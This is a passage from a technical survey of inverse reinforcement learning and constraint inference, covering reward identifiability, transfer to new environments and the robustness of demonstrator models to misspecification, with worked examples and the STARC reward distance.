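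When they made a simple grid more random, constraint violations rose only slightly with their method, while methods based on ordinary entropy did worse. Their method was still usually better on simulated robots with deterministic dynamics, where the two kinds of entropy coincide, so causal entropy can't be the only reason it did better. The results depended heavily on the weight of the entropy bonus. A simulated swimming robot broke its constraint at 33% of time steps with a weight of $10^{-5}$, at 0.2% with $10^{-4}$ and at 12% with $10^{-3}$.

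They also tested their method on a highway driving benchmark based on recordings of German traffic, where it again did best. But the benchmark's designers had chosen the constraints arbitrarily, and some cars violated them before moving. Even an agent trained on the true constraints could not avoid every violation.

Different people can obey the same rules while wanting different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) sorts demonstrations into groups, fits a separate reward to each group, and looks for constraints that all the groups share. On a small deterministic grid, half of the 20 demonstrations came from an agent that liked grass and half from one that liked rocks, and neither agent could enter water. The method learned both preferences and identified water as forbidden, but it also forbade some ordinary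 tiles that neither agent had visited.

The average squared error of its constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Sorting by preference can explain little of this gap. In a separate test with 50 sets of demonstrations, the error was 0.027 when the method fitted one reward to everyone and 0.023 when it fitted two, a small difference compared with the variation between sets.

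### Learners with other assumptions

Many researchers write specifications in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) explains the main operators, which are $\mathcal{G}$ ("always"), $\mathcal{F}$ ("eventually") and $\mathcal{U}$ ("until"). For example, "avoid lava and recharge" becomes $\mathcal{G}\,\neg\text{lava} \wedge \mathcal{F}\,\text{charger}$.

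Several methods learn such rules with a different demonstrator model, or with none. Chou, Berenson and Ozay's 2018 constraint method relies on near-optimal behaviour. As Scobee and Sastry describe it, the method looks for trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstrated one. If someone walks 12 metres when a 10-metre path is available, the method infers that something on the shorter path is forbidden. One demonstration can be very informative, but the inferred constraint would be false if the walker just preferred the view on the longer path. The method also doesn't identify which part of the shorter path is most likely to be forbidden.

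In 2020 Chou, Ozay and Berenson applied similar reasoning to temporal logic. According to *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, their method proposes positive and negative examples much as DISS does, but it requires deterministic dynamics and an approximately optimal demonstrator. Kasenberg and Scheutz's 2017 method also builds on optimal control and searches by randomly changing a formula. Ankit Shah and colleagues took a Bayesian approach in 2018 and searched by listing candidates.

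*LATMOS* (Zhan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to tell correct performances of a task from incorrect ones, using only recordings of successes and no model of the demonstrator. It creates failures by keeping the beginning of a recording and replacing the rest with random observations. This works if a random continuation almost always fails, which is plausible for a cooking video. It is less plausible for an easy requirement such as avoiding lava, which random moves satisfied 29% of the time in the earlier gridworld test. Many of the artificial failures would then be mislabeled successes.

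Errors can also come from the recording rather than the demonstrator. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) covers the case where a faulty sensor may have changed some observations. The method considers every version of a recording that differs from it in at most $k$ places, and looks for a short formula that fits at least one version of each recording. A recording of ten steps with four yes-or-no observations each has 41 possible versions if $k$ is 1 and 821 if $k$ is 2. Someone has to know $k$ in advance and label each recording as a success or a failure.

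These methods need different data, and they react differently to a demonstration that breaks the task without anyone noticing:

| Method | Data it needs | Effect of one unnoticed failure |
|---|---|---|
| *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* | A few unlabelled demonstrations and the dynamics | Small if the demonstrator's choices were sensible |
| Scobee and Sastry | Unlabelled demonstrations, the dynamics and the reward | The method can't infer the constraint that was broken |
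| Chou and colleagues (2018) | Near-optimal demonstrations and the reward | The method treats the forbidden place as safe |
| Zhan and colleagues | Successful demonstrations only | The network learns to accept the failure |
| Fahim and colleagues | Labelled successes and failures, and a limit on recording errors | The formula must fit the wrong label, unless the user allows some exceptions |

### Asking about the cases that matter

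A learner that can ask questions can seek information directly instead of waiting for an informative demonstration. Roy and Huang (2026) present an algorithm for this in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. It keeps a list of every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the answers so far. It takes its current best formula and an alternative, finds a sequence of events that one accepts and the other rejects, and asks a person whether that sequence is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas.

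For example, a robot might have to deliver each object before picking up another. One candidate rule requires only that a delivery follow every pickup. The sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver" satisfies this candidate but breaks the true rule, which forbids the second pickup. The algorithm needed 20 answers in this example, or 16 if the person also said that a delivery must follow every pickup.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates. When the algorithm compared all the rivals, it identified every target. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 further answers when questions could be about any sequence, and 2.5 when they were limited to sequences possible in a given environment. However, a computer program answered in place of a person and never made a mistake, and the algorithm was given the size of the target formula to within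 one symbol.

Questions can also cover situations that no demonstration could show. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* points out that if a map has no lava, watching a robot there can't reveal whether it must avoid lava. A question could reveal this, unless the questions are limited to sequences that can happen on that map, as in Roy and Huang's second set of tests.

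## What demonstrations leave undetermined when the model is right

Some facts about a demonstrator's goal cannot be learned from any number of demonstrations. To rule out a shortage of data, suppose the demonstrator really is an MCE agent and the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor, the rationality coefficient $\beta$ and the exact probability of every action in every state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that even this information does not determine the reward.

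With six states and four actions, there are 24 rewards to find. The four probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only 18 independent numbers. One number per state is missing, and it is the state's soft value. The observer can choose any values $v(s)$ at all, and exactly one reward then explains the policy:

$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[v(s')\big]$$

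This is the MCE policy formula, rearranged. If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s)$. The same behaviour could therefore come from an agent that likes certain actions for their own sake and doesn't care where they lead.

For example, suppose someone in a corridor can open a door on the left to a room with coffee or a door on the right to an empty room. The trajectory ends after one step in either room. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a person who opens the left door 80% of the time may value the coffee at 1.54, which discounts to $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ at the door. Or the person may not care about coffee and value opening the left door itself at 1.39.

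### Two ways to move reward around

Potential shaping picks a number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see that the policy stays the same, try $V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$ as the new soft value. The new Q-value is then

$$Q'(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma V(s') - \gamma\Phi(s')\big] = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

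Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from every Q-value in a state lowers their log-sum-exp by $\Phi(s)$, so $V'$ solves the new equations. This solution is unique when $\gamma < 1$. The difference $Q - V$ is unchanged, so the policy is too. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case where the potential is the same in every state.

Redistribution over next states is any change that leaves the expected reward of each action alone:

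$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R'(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')\big]$$

If an action leads to two states equally often, the reward for one outcome can rise by 5 and the reward for the other can fall by 5 without changing the behavior the model predicts. The reward for a transition that never happens can take any value.

In the corridor, a potential of 1.54 in the coffee room moves the reward from drinking coffee to entering the room. To turn this into a reward for going through the left door, redistribution must also change the rewards for two impossible transitions. The reward must be 1.39 for going through the left door into the empty room and zero for going through the right door into the coffee room.

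Skalse and Abate prove that these are the only ambiguities when the coefficient is known. If two rewards give the same policy, the formula above holds for both, with soft values $V_1$ and $V_2$. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels $\log\pi$, so the rewards differ by potential shaping with $\Phi = V_1 - V_2$, up to a redistribution. The Boltzmann-rational model has the same ambiguities. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for MCE agents to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also change freely on events of probability zero.

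An unknown coefficient adds one more, the scale of the rewards. Multiplying the soft Bellman equation by $\beta$ shows why doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves behaviour unchanged:

$$\beta Q(s,a) = \beta r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s',a')}\Big]$$

The policy depends only on $\beta Q$, which depends on $\beta$ and $r$ only through their product, so demonstrations cannot determine the scale of the reward separately from $\beta$. This matters when adding the inferred rewards of two people, because the result depends on their relative scales.

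### Harmless at home, harmful elsewhere

These ambiguities don't affect the choice of policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Along any trajectory, the shaping terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. Redistribution doesn't change expected returns, and a positive scale factor multiplies them all equally. Skalse and Abate also prove the converse, that two rewards rank all policies the same way only if they differ by some combination of these three changes. An MCE demonstrator with an unknown coefficient therefore reveals the complete ranking of policies in that environment and nothing else about the reward.

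Many uses of an inferred reward involve a different environment from the one in which the demonstrations were recorded. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's high tax on new cars, which had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. The researchers estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict behaviour under other taxes.

Suppose someone swaps the two rooms in the corridor. The probability of opening the left door falls from 80% to 20% if the demonstrator likes coffee, but stays at 80% if the demonstrator likes the left door itself. The two rewards were equivalent before the swap, but now a different door is better under each.

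Even a tiny change in the dynamics can have this effect. Suppose that the left door now opens onto an empty lift shaft 1% of the time. The demonstrator never fell down the shaft, so the data fit a reward of −1,000 for falling as well as they fit +1,000. The risk of falling therefore adds either −10 or +10 to the expected reward for choosing the left door, and either amount outweighs the reward for coffee. Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics differ at all, there are pairs of rewards that both fit the demonstrations but rank policies in the new environment in orders arbitrarily close to opposite.

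They prove the same for a change of discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. For example, if there is a biscuit worth 1 at the right-hand door and $\gamma = 0.9$, coffee worth 1.54 in the next step is worth 1.39 at the door, which is more than the biscuit. A shaped reward that pays 1.39 on entering the coffee room leads to the same choice. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the coffee is worth only 0.77 at the door, which is less than the biscuit, but the shaped reward still pays 1.39, so the two rewards lead to different choices.

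These theorems are about the worst candidate rewards. An algorithm might choose a reward that transfers well, but the demonstrations can't confirm that it has.

### Restricting the reward

One remedy is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. The formula for $r$ must then give the same answer for every action, so for any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s' \mid s,a}\big[v(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \mid s,b}\big[v(s')\big]\Big)$$

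In the corridor, this assumption rules out a liking for the left door and makes the coffee room worth 1.54 more than the empty one. It is partly testable, because six states and four actions give 18 independent equations for six unknown values, and most policies don't satisfy them all.

This is the setting of the adversarial IRL theorem, which requires deterministic dynamics and linked states. Cao and colleagues found that its conditions were imprecise about the role of the actions. They proved that with deterministic dynamics, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. The same holds in a random environment if each state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states.

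Tasks of a fixed length also help identify the reward, because near the end the demonstrator has less future to consider and their choices depend more on immediate rewards. Someone who reaches the corridor with one step left has no time to drink the coffee, so if they still open the left door 80% of the time, they must like the door itself. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extend it to random ones. The method works only if the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows any reward given at the end.

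In a deterministic environment, the ambiguity disappears if the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps, and the task lasts at least $d+1$ steps. Gleave and Toyer's chessboard also fails this condition, because every move changes the colour of the agent's cell. Every trajectory alternates between colours, so a bonus for white cells never affects a choice. If the reward can vary over time, the ambiguity returns, and one number for each state at each step is left undetermined. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses among the candidate rewards by preferring sparse or low-rank ones.

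Another option is to fix some rewards by convention. If we set the reward of one action in each state to zero, the formula determines every $v(s)$ and so every other reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) recovers a normalised reward, which may depend on the action. But the reward chosen by convention can be wrong. The coffee room has only one action, so we would have to set its reward to zero and would wrongly conclude that the demonstrator likes the left door.

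### Several environments

Swapping the rooms and watching again would settle whether the demonstrator likes coffee or the door. In general, suppose that two demonstrators share a reward and a coefficient but have different dynamics or discount factors. The formula must give the same reward for both, so

$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1\big[v_1(s')\big] - v_2(s) + \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2\big[v_2(s')\big] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}$$

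for every state and action. These are linear equations in $2|S|$ unknown values, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Cao and colleagues show that they determine the reward up to a constant if the environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run: the matrix of coefficients must have rank $2|S| - 1$. The matrix contains only the dynamics and the discount factors, so an observer can run the test before collecting any demonstrations.

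Two demonstrators can pass the test even if they differ only modestly. On a grid of 100 cells, a pair whose moves were random 20% and 40% of the time passed, and so did a pair with the same dynamics but different discount factors. When only the discount factor differs, the condition is the same as the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single demonstrator.

Errors in the estimated dynamics can make a failing matrix appear to pass. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed $\varepsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the discount factors, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in each transition matrix. With four actions and discount factors of at most 0.9, this threshold is at most about $2.5\varepsilon$.

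The observer must also know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) searched over them instead of assuming they were known. In a toy domain with two demonstrators, it found a reward that reproduced both policies for every pair of discount factors, but about 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

Some rewards cannot be identified however many demonstrators we observe. If an agent's actions don't affect the weather, its choices never reveal that it likes sunshine. Rolland and colleagues prove that any variable the agent cannot affect makes it impossible to identify the reward fully. They tested a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. Full identification required a matrix of rank 799, but the model's matrix had a rank of only 552.

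A reward can still transfer to a new environment without being fully identified. A liking for sunshine that no choice can reveal won't affect choices in a similar environment either. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test, which shows whether every reward that fits the observed environments gives an optimal policy in a particular new one. The investment model passed this test for a company with far more variable productivity. On a windy grid, a reward learned from four demonstrators with different winds transferred to other wind patterns, and adding more demonstrators didn't improve the result. When the researchers assumed that the company's reward was a weighted sum of three known features, two demonstrators were enough to identify it exactly.

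### Choosing what to watch

An observer who can alter the environment can choose the changes that reveal the most about the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that if the observer may choose any dynamics, a logarithmic number of experiments reveals as much about the reward as behaviour can. If the observer must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal.

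Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add guarantees for a limited number of demonstrations. They assume an MCE demonstrator with a known coefficient, a reward that is linear in known features, and a finite set of available dynamics. For each environment, they measure how much the optimal policy would change if the reward weights moved slightly in each direction. Directions that leave the policy unchanged, such as potential shaping, can't be learned from any amount of data in that environment.

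Their algorithm first cycles through all the environments to estimate the weights roughly. It then repeatedly selects the environment where demonstrations would reveal most about the directions in weight space that are still uncertain. In the corridor, after the demonstrator has opened the doors many times, the algorithm would select the version with the rooms swapped.

After $n$ rounds, the learned policy's loss in the worst of the available environments is at most of order $1/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. The same rate holds for dynamics outside this set, but some error may remain however many rounds are run. In experiments, the method needed as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

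The guarantee begins only after the first phase, and the bound on the length of that phase grows with the number of environments. The information it requires grows with the fourth power of trajectory length. Villin and colleagues call this bound conservative and report that a much shorter first phase worked well.

### Optimal demonstrators reveal less

A demonstrator who always acts optimally opens the left door every time, whether the coffee is worth 1 or 10. An MCE demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ opens it 71% of the time if the coffee is worth 1, and all but about one time in 8,100 if it is worth 10. We can therefore infer how much worse the other choice is from how often the MCE demonstrator makes it.

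Under the optimality model, Skalse and Abate show, an observer can choose a new value $\psi(s)$ for every state and then any reward $R'$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\psi(s')\big] \le \psi(s)$$

with equality exactly for the optimal actions. The inequality leaves the rewards of all other actions free to fall without limit. Except in environments with one state and two actions, some rewards with the same optimal actions always rank the remaining policies differently. Someone who wants to know the second-best plan, because the best has become too expensive, may therefore get the wrong answer.

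The MCE model's advantage depends on observing rare choices. If the coffee is worth 11 instead of 10, the right door's share of choices falls from one in 8,100 to one in 20,000, and an observer needs many thousands of demonstrations to notice the difference. The advantage also depends on the mistakes following the assumed formula, which the next section examines.

### Tasks that no behaviour separates

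The same reasoning applies to task specifications. Suppose two specifications $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ give the same policy with the same coefficient $\beta$, and let $D$ be the difference between their soft values at a given history. The policy fixes $Q - V$, so the Q-values of every action must differ by $D$ too. Since a Q-value is the average soft value at the next step, the average of $D$ at the next step must equal its current value, whichever action the agent takes. At the end of the trajectory, $D$ equals $\beta(\varphi_1 - \varphi_2)$. So demonstrations can't distinguish the two tasks exactly when, from every point onwards, the difference between their probabilities of success doesn't depend on what the agent does.

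With deterministic dynamics, the only tasks this leaves indistinguishable are those that agree on every trajectory possible in that environment, plus the trivial pair in which one task accepts every trajectory and the other accepts none. For example, tasks that differ only in the lava rule agree on every trajectory if the map has no lava.

When dynamics are random, different task specifications can produce the same behaviour, just as redistributed rewards can. Suppose that a robot can press a button that turns a lamp red or green with equal probability. "Make the lamp red" and "make the lamp green" both succeed half the time if the robot presses the button and never otherwise, so they produce the same behaviour. Demonstrations could distinguish the two tasks if there were a second button that usually turned the lamp red.

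An unknown coefficient matters less for task specifications than for rewards, because success always scores 1 and failure 0. But if the coefficient may be negative, demonstrations also can't distinguish a task from its opposite, as in the gridworld test.

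## What theory proves about a wrong demonstrator model

The results so far assume that the demonstrator follows exactly the rule in the observer's model, but no person does. Skalse and Abate cite research that found detectable differences between human demonstrations and ones simulated from the standard models. They expect nobody will ever write a fully accurate model of human behaviour, except perhaps in narrow domains. So it matters how far the assumed model can differ from the demonstrator's actual behaviour before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

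Their 2023 framework describes the problem with two rules, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. The demonstrator has a true reward $R^*$ and behaves according to a rule $g$. The observer assumes a rule $f$ and looks for a reward $R_H$ that would produce the same policy:

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

If $f$ and $g$ differ, the observer's model is misspecified. The model is robust to this misspecification if, for every $R^*$, every $R_H$ that solves the equation is equivalent to $R^*$.

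The definition also requires that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can. Otherwise the equation may have no solution, and the outcome then depends on how the particular algorithm handles that case. Finally, $f$ must recover an equivalent reward when the demonstrator follows $f$. This rules out cases where the observer's model can't recover an equivalent reward from some policies, but the demonstrator happens never to produce them.

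Skalse and Abate use two definitions of equivalent rewards. The weaker one requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Suppose someone chooses between tea, coffee and water every morning, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If an observer infers rewards of 2, 0 and 1, the optimal policy is still right, and a machine that acts on these rewards will serve tea. But the ranking is wrong, so when the tea runs out, the machine will serve water instead of coffee.

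A short lemma describes everything that a model tolerates. If $f$ recovers an equivalent reward when it is correct, then it is robust to a different rule $g$ exactly when

$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad \text{for every reward } R$$

where $t$ replaces each reward with an equivalent one. In other words, the demonstrator may act like the assumed kind of agent with a different reward, as long as that reward is equivalent to the demonstrator's own. A model therefore tolerates errors only if its policies depend on something that the chosen equivalence ignores. Doubling every reward, for example, makes an MCE agent more consistent but leaves the ordering of policies alone.

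### What each model tolerates

Applied to the three standard models, the lemma gives these results:

| Assumed model | It keeps the optimal policies if the demonstrator… | It keeps the ordering if the demonstrator… |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | takes all the optimal actions and no others, so that the model is right | (no guarantee, even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann-rational | takes the best actions most often in every state, and every action sometimes | is Boltzmann-rational, with any coefficient |
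| MCE | acts as an MCE agent would for some reward with the same optimal policies | is an MCE agent, with any coefficient |

The optimality model tolerates no misspecification. It assumes that the actions the demonstrator takes in a state are exactly the optimal ones, so if they are not, the inferred reward has different optimal policies from the true reward.

The Boltzmann-rational model is much more robust to errors about the demonstrator. An observer who uses it infers Q-values from the logarithms of the action probabilities, so the most likely action always comes out as the best. Suppose a demonstrator takes the best of four actions 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, whereas a Boltzmann-rational agent would take the worst action less often than the second best. The observer would correctly identify the best action but would wrongly conclude that the other three are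 equally bad.

Taken literally, the condition requires the demonstrator to choose equally good options equally often. If two routes around an obstacle are equally good, someone who habitually goes left violates it, and the observer would infer that left is better. A machine that acts on this inference still does as well as possible, because left is one of the best routes.

Keeping the ordering is harder. The shopper from an earlier section had a coefficient of 1 for yoghurt and 5 for cars, and an observer who assumed a coefficient of 1 for both inferred that the two choices mattered equally. The observer still knows which yoghurt and which car are better. But if an assistant can get only one of the two right, getting the yoghurt right is worth 0.8 more to the shopper, while the two plans are equal under the inferred reward. The theorem allows the coefficient to differ between reward functions,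 but not between states.

Skalse and Abate could not find an intuitive description of the demonstrators for whom the MCE model preserves the optimal policies. They place its overall robustness between that of the other two models. MCE agents do not meet the Boltzmann-rational model's condition, because their most likely action is not always the best one.

### A reversed preference

The earlier example with ten worthless actions shows what can go wrong. Action $a$ is worth 1, while action $b$ leads to a choice among ten actions worth nothing. With $\beta = 1$, an MCE agent picks $b$ 79% of the time, because it values the later choice at $\ln 10$. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent attributes the whole preference to reward:

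$$Q(b) - Q(a) = \log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)} = \ln 10 - 1 \approx 1.30$$

The observer concludes that $b$ is better by 1.30, but $a$ is actually better by 1. A machine that maximised the inferred reward would choose $b$ every time and collect no true reward.

The opposite mistake can also reverse a preference. Suppose that $a$ is worth 0, each of the ten later actions is worth 1, and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. This demonstrator picks $b$ 73% of the time. An observer who assumes an MCE agent attributes 2.30 of $b$'s value to the choice of actions that follows it, and concludes that each of the ten actions is worth 1.30 less than $a$. Skalse and Abate prove that when two models can produce the same set of policies, reward inference is robust either to both ways of mistaking one model for the other or to neither.

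Every state in their framework has the same number of actions, but reversals happen there too. Suppose $a$ leads to a choice between options worth 0.5 and −10, and $b$ leads to a choice between two options worth 0. The soft values are about 0.50 and 0.69, so an MCE agent picks $b$ 55% of the time, although the best plan starts with $a$.

Reversals become rarer as behaviour becomes more consistent. In the example with ten actions, the log odds in favour of $b$ are $\ln 10 - \beta$, so the demonstrator picks $a$ more often once $\beta$ exceeds 2.30. At $\beta = 5$, an observer who knows $\beta$ but assumes the Boltzmann-rational model correctly infers that $a$ is better, but only by 0.54, about half the true difference.

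The Boltzmann-rational observer cannot detect this error from the demonstrations. Its fitted model predicts that the demonstrator will choose $b$ 79% of the time, which exactly matches the demonstrator's behaviour. Both models can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability, so a perfect fit in one environment is no evidence that the model is correct. For the same reason, the error does not affect a machine that only imitates the demonstrator by running the fitted policy. It matters when someone optimises the inferred reward or treats it as a description of what the demonstrator wants.

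A change to the environment can expose the error. If someone removed nine of the ten actions, the MCE demonstrator would pick $b$ only 27% of the time, while the observer would still expect 79%.

### A wrong discount factor

An observer who knows the demonstrator's rule for choosing actions can still be wrong about the demonstrator's discount factor. Skalse and Abate consider this likely, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and the one a demonstrator used is hard to determine afterwards.

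The trouble comes from potential shaping, which leaves behaviour unchanged only if the agent discounts at the rate used to do the shaping. Start with a reward of zero everywhere, and shape it with a potential $\Phi$ and a discount factor $\gamma_1$:

$$R'(s, a, s') = \gamma_1 \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent that discounts at $\gamma_2$ gets the return

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma_2^t \big[\gamma_1 \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2) \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma_2^t\, \Phi(s_{t+1})$$

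Each state after the first appears twice on the left, once as the state the agent enters and once as the state it leaves. The two terms cancel if $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2$. If not, the agent behaves as if it received $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\Phi(s')$ for entering each state $s'$.

For example, suppose the potential is 100 in one room and zero elsewhere, with $\gamma_1 = 0.9$. The shaped reward adds 90 for entering the room and subtracts 100 for leaving on the next step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 90, so the agent has no reason to enter or avoid the room. The net value of a visit is −5 at a discount factor of 0.95, where the loss counts as 95, and +5 at 0.85.

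Suppose a demonstrator wanders at random and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The zero reward and the shaped reward both fit this behaviour. If the true discount factor is 0.95, a machine that plans with the true factor and the shaped reward will avoid the room, although the demonstrator didn't care about it. A smaller error in the discount factor can cause the same problem, because the demonstrations don't limit the size of the potential. With factors of 0.9 and 0.901, a potential of 5,000 would again give each visit a penalty of 5.

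Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer has the discount factor wrong, no model whose policies are unchanged by shaping can guarantee even that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, unless actions have no influence on what happens next. This result covers all three standard models. Improving the rule for choosing actions doesn't help if the new rule still uses ordinary Q-values, because shaping changes every Q-value in a state by the same amount. Their 2024 work left open whether a similar theorem holds for people who discount hyperbolically.

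### Wrong dynamics

The same argument applies to the dynamics, with redistribution over next states in place of shaping. Someone who transfers a reward to a new environment knows that something has changed, but an observer with a false belief about the dynamics faces the same ambiguity without knowing it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give the example of a grid with a slippery floor. An agent that tries to move right goes right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right, each a third of the time. The other directions work the same way, and the edges of the grid wrap around. Suppose the demonstrator likes going right and the observer believes the floor isn't slippery.

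The observer infers a reward of, say, 1 for moving straight right and −1 for moving straight left. Diagonal moves never happen in the observer's model, so their rewards can take any value. If they are −5 for rightward diagonals and 5 for leftward ones, then trying to go right on the real floor has an expected reward of $(1 - 5 - 5)/3 = -3$, and trying to go left has an expected reward of 3, so a machine that used this reward there would go left.

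Judging the reward on the imagined floor instead doesn't solve the problem, because the demonstrator's behaviour can then fit more than one reward. Consider a demonstrator who gets −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On the slippery floor, trying to go right is worth $(-1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1$, the same as for someone who gets 1 for every rightward move. The two demonstrators behave identically on that floor, but they would go in opposite directions on a floor without slips.

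### Measuring the distance between rewards

These theorems treat rewards as either equivalent or not, so a small error in the model might still cause only a small error in the reward. To find out, Skalse and Abate needed a measure of how different two rewards are.

The Euclidean distance between two lists of rewards, which Hong and colleagues had used in an earlier analysis, is misleading here. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing any preference, and rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are close together but express opposite preferences. Under EPIC, the most popular distance designed for rewards at the time, redistribution over next states can move two rewards almost as far apart as possible, although they still put all policies in the same order.

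Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which they and other colleagues had introduced in 2023. Computing it takes three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from the given one only by shaping and redistribution, find the smallest, measured by the sum of squares. Call this the canonical form.
2. Divide the canonical form by its length, so that scale no longer matters. If it is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
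3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

In the example with three drinks there is only one state, so shaping just adds a constant to every reward, and the canonical form is the reward minus its average. The distances from the true reward are then easy to compute:

| Reward for tea, coffee, water | Canonical form | Distance from (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | 10, 0, −10 | 0 |
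| 2, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 0.5 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 3, 0, 3 | 1, −2, 1 | 0.71 |
| 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |

A distance of 0 means that the two rewards put all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that the orders are opposite. Between these extremes, the distance limits how much harm the wrong reward can do. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy under the true reward $R_1$. If the inferred reward $R_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ loses at most

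$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2)$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant for the environment. A similar lower bound, with a smaller constant, holds for the most harmful switch. The reward of 2, 0 and 1, for example, approves a switch from coffee to water, which loses half of the range between the best policy and the worst. Any other distance with both kinds of bound agrees with STARC up to constant factors, and Skalse and Abate regard this as a reason to treat it as the right measure.

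### Robustness within a margin

With a distance between rewards, the definition of robustness can allow small errors. A model $f$ is robust to a rule $g$ within a margin $\varepsilon$ if every reward the observer could infer lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The other conditions carry over from the 2023 framework.

For the MCE and Boltzmann-rational models, the exact description also carries over. The demonstrator has to act as the assumed kind of agent would for some reward within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's own. Apart from shaping, redistribution and scaling, this allows a change to the reward of at most $\sin(2\arcsin\varepsilon)$ times the length of its canonical form. A margin of 0.1 therefore allows a change of about 20%. (The 2024 conference paper printed a formula that gives half as much, and Skalse and Abate's longer paper from later that year corrected it.)

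This description is exact but hard to apply to a real person, because nobody can easily tell whether someone's habits match those of an MCE agent with a slightly different reward. Skalse and Abate therefore also studied particular kinds of error.

#### Small changes to the policy

One natural way to define a small misspecification is that the demonstrator's action probabilities are always close to those the model predicts. Under every such deviation of size up to $\delta$, the error in the inferred reward provably stays within $\varepsilon$ exactly when any two rewards more than $\varepsilon$ apart lead to policies more than $\delta$ apart. No continuous model, including the MCE and Boltzmann-rational models, meets this condition for any $\varepsilon$ below 1, however small $\delta$ is.

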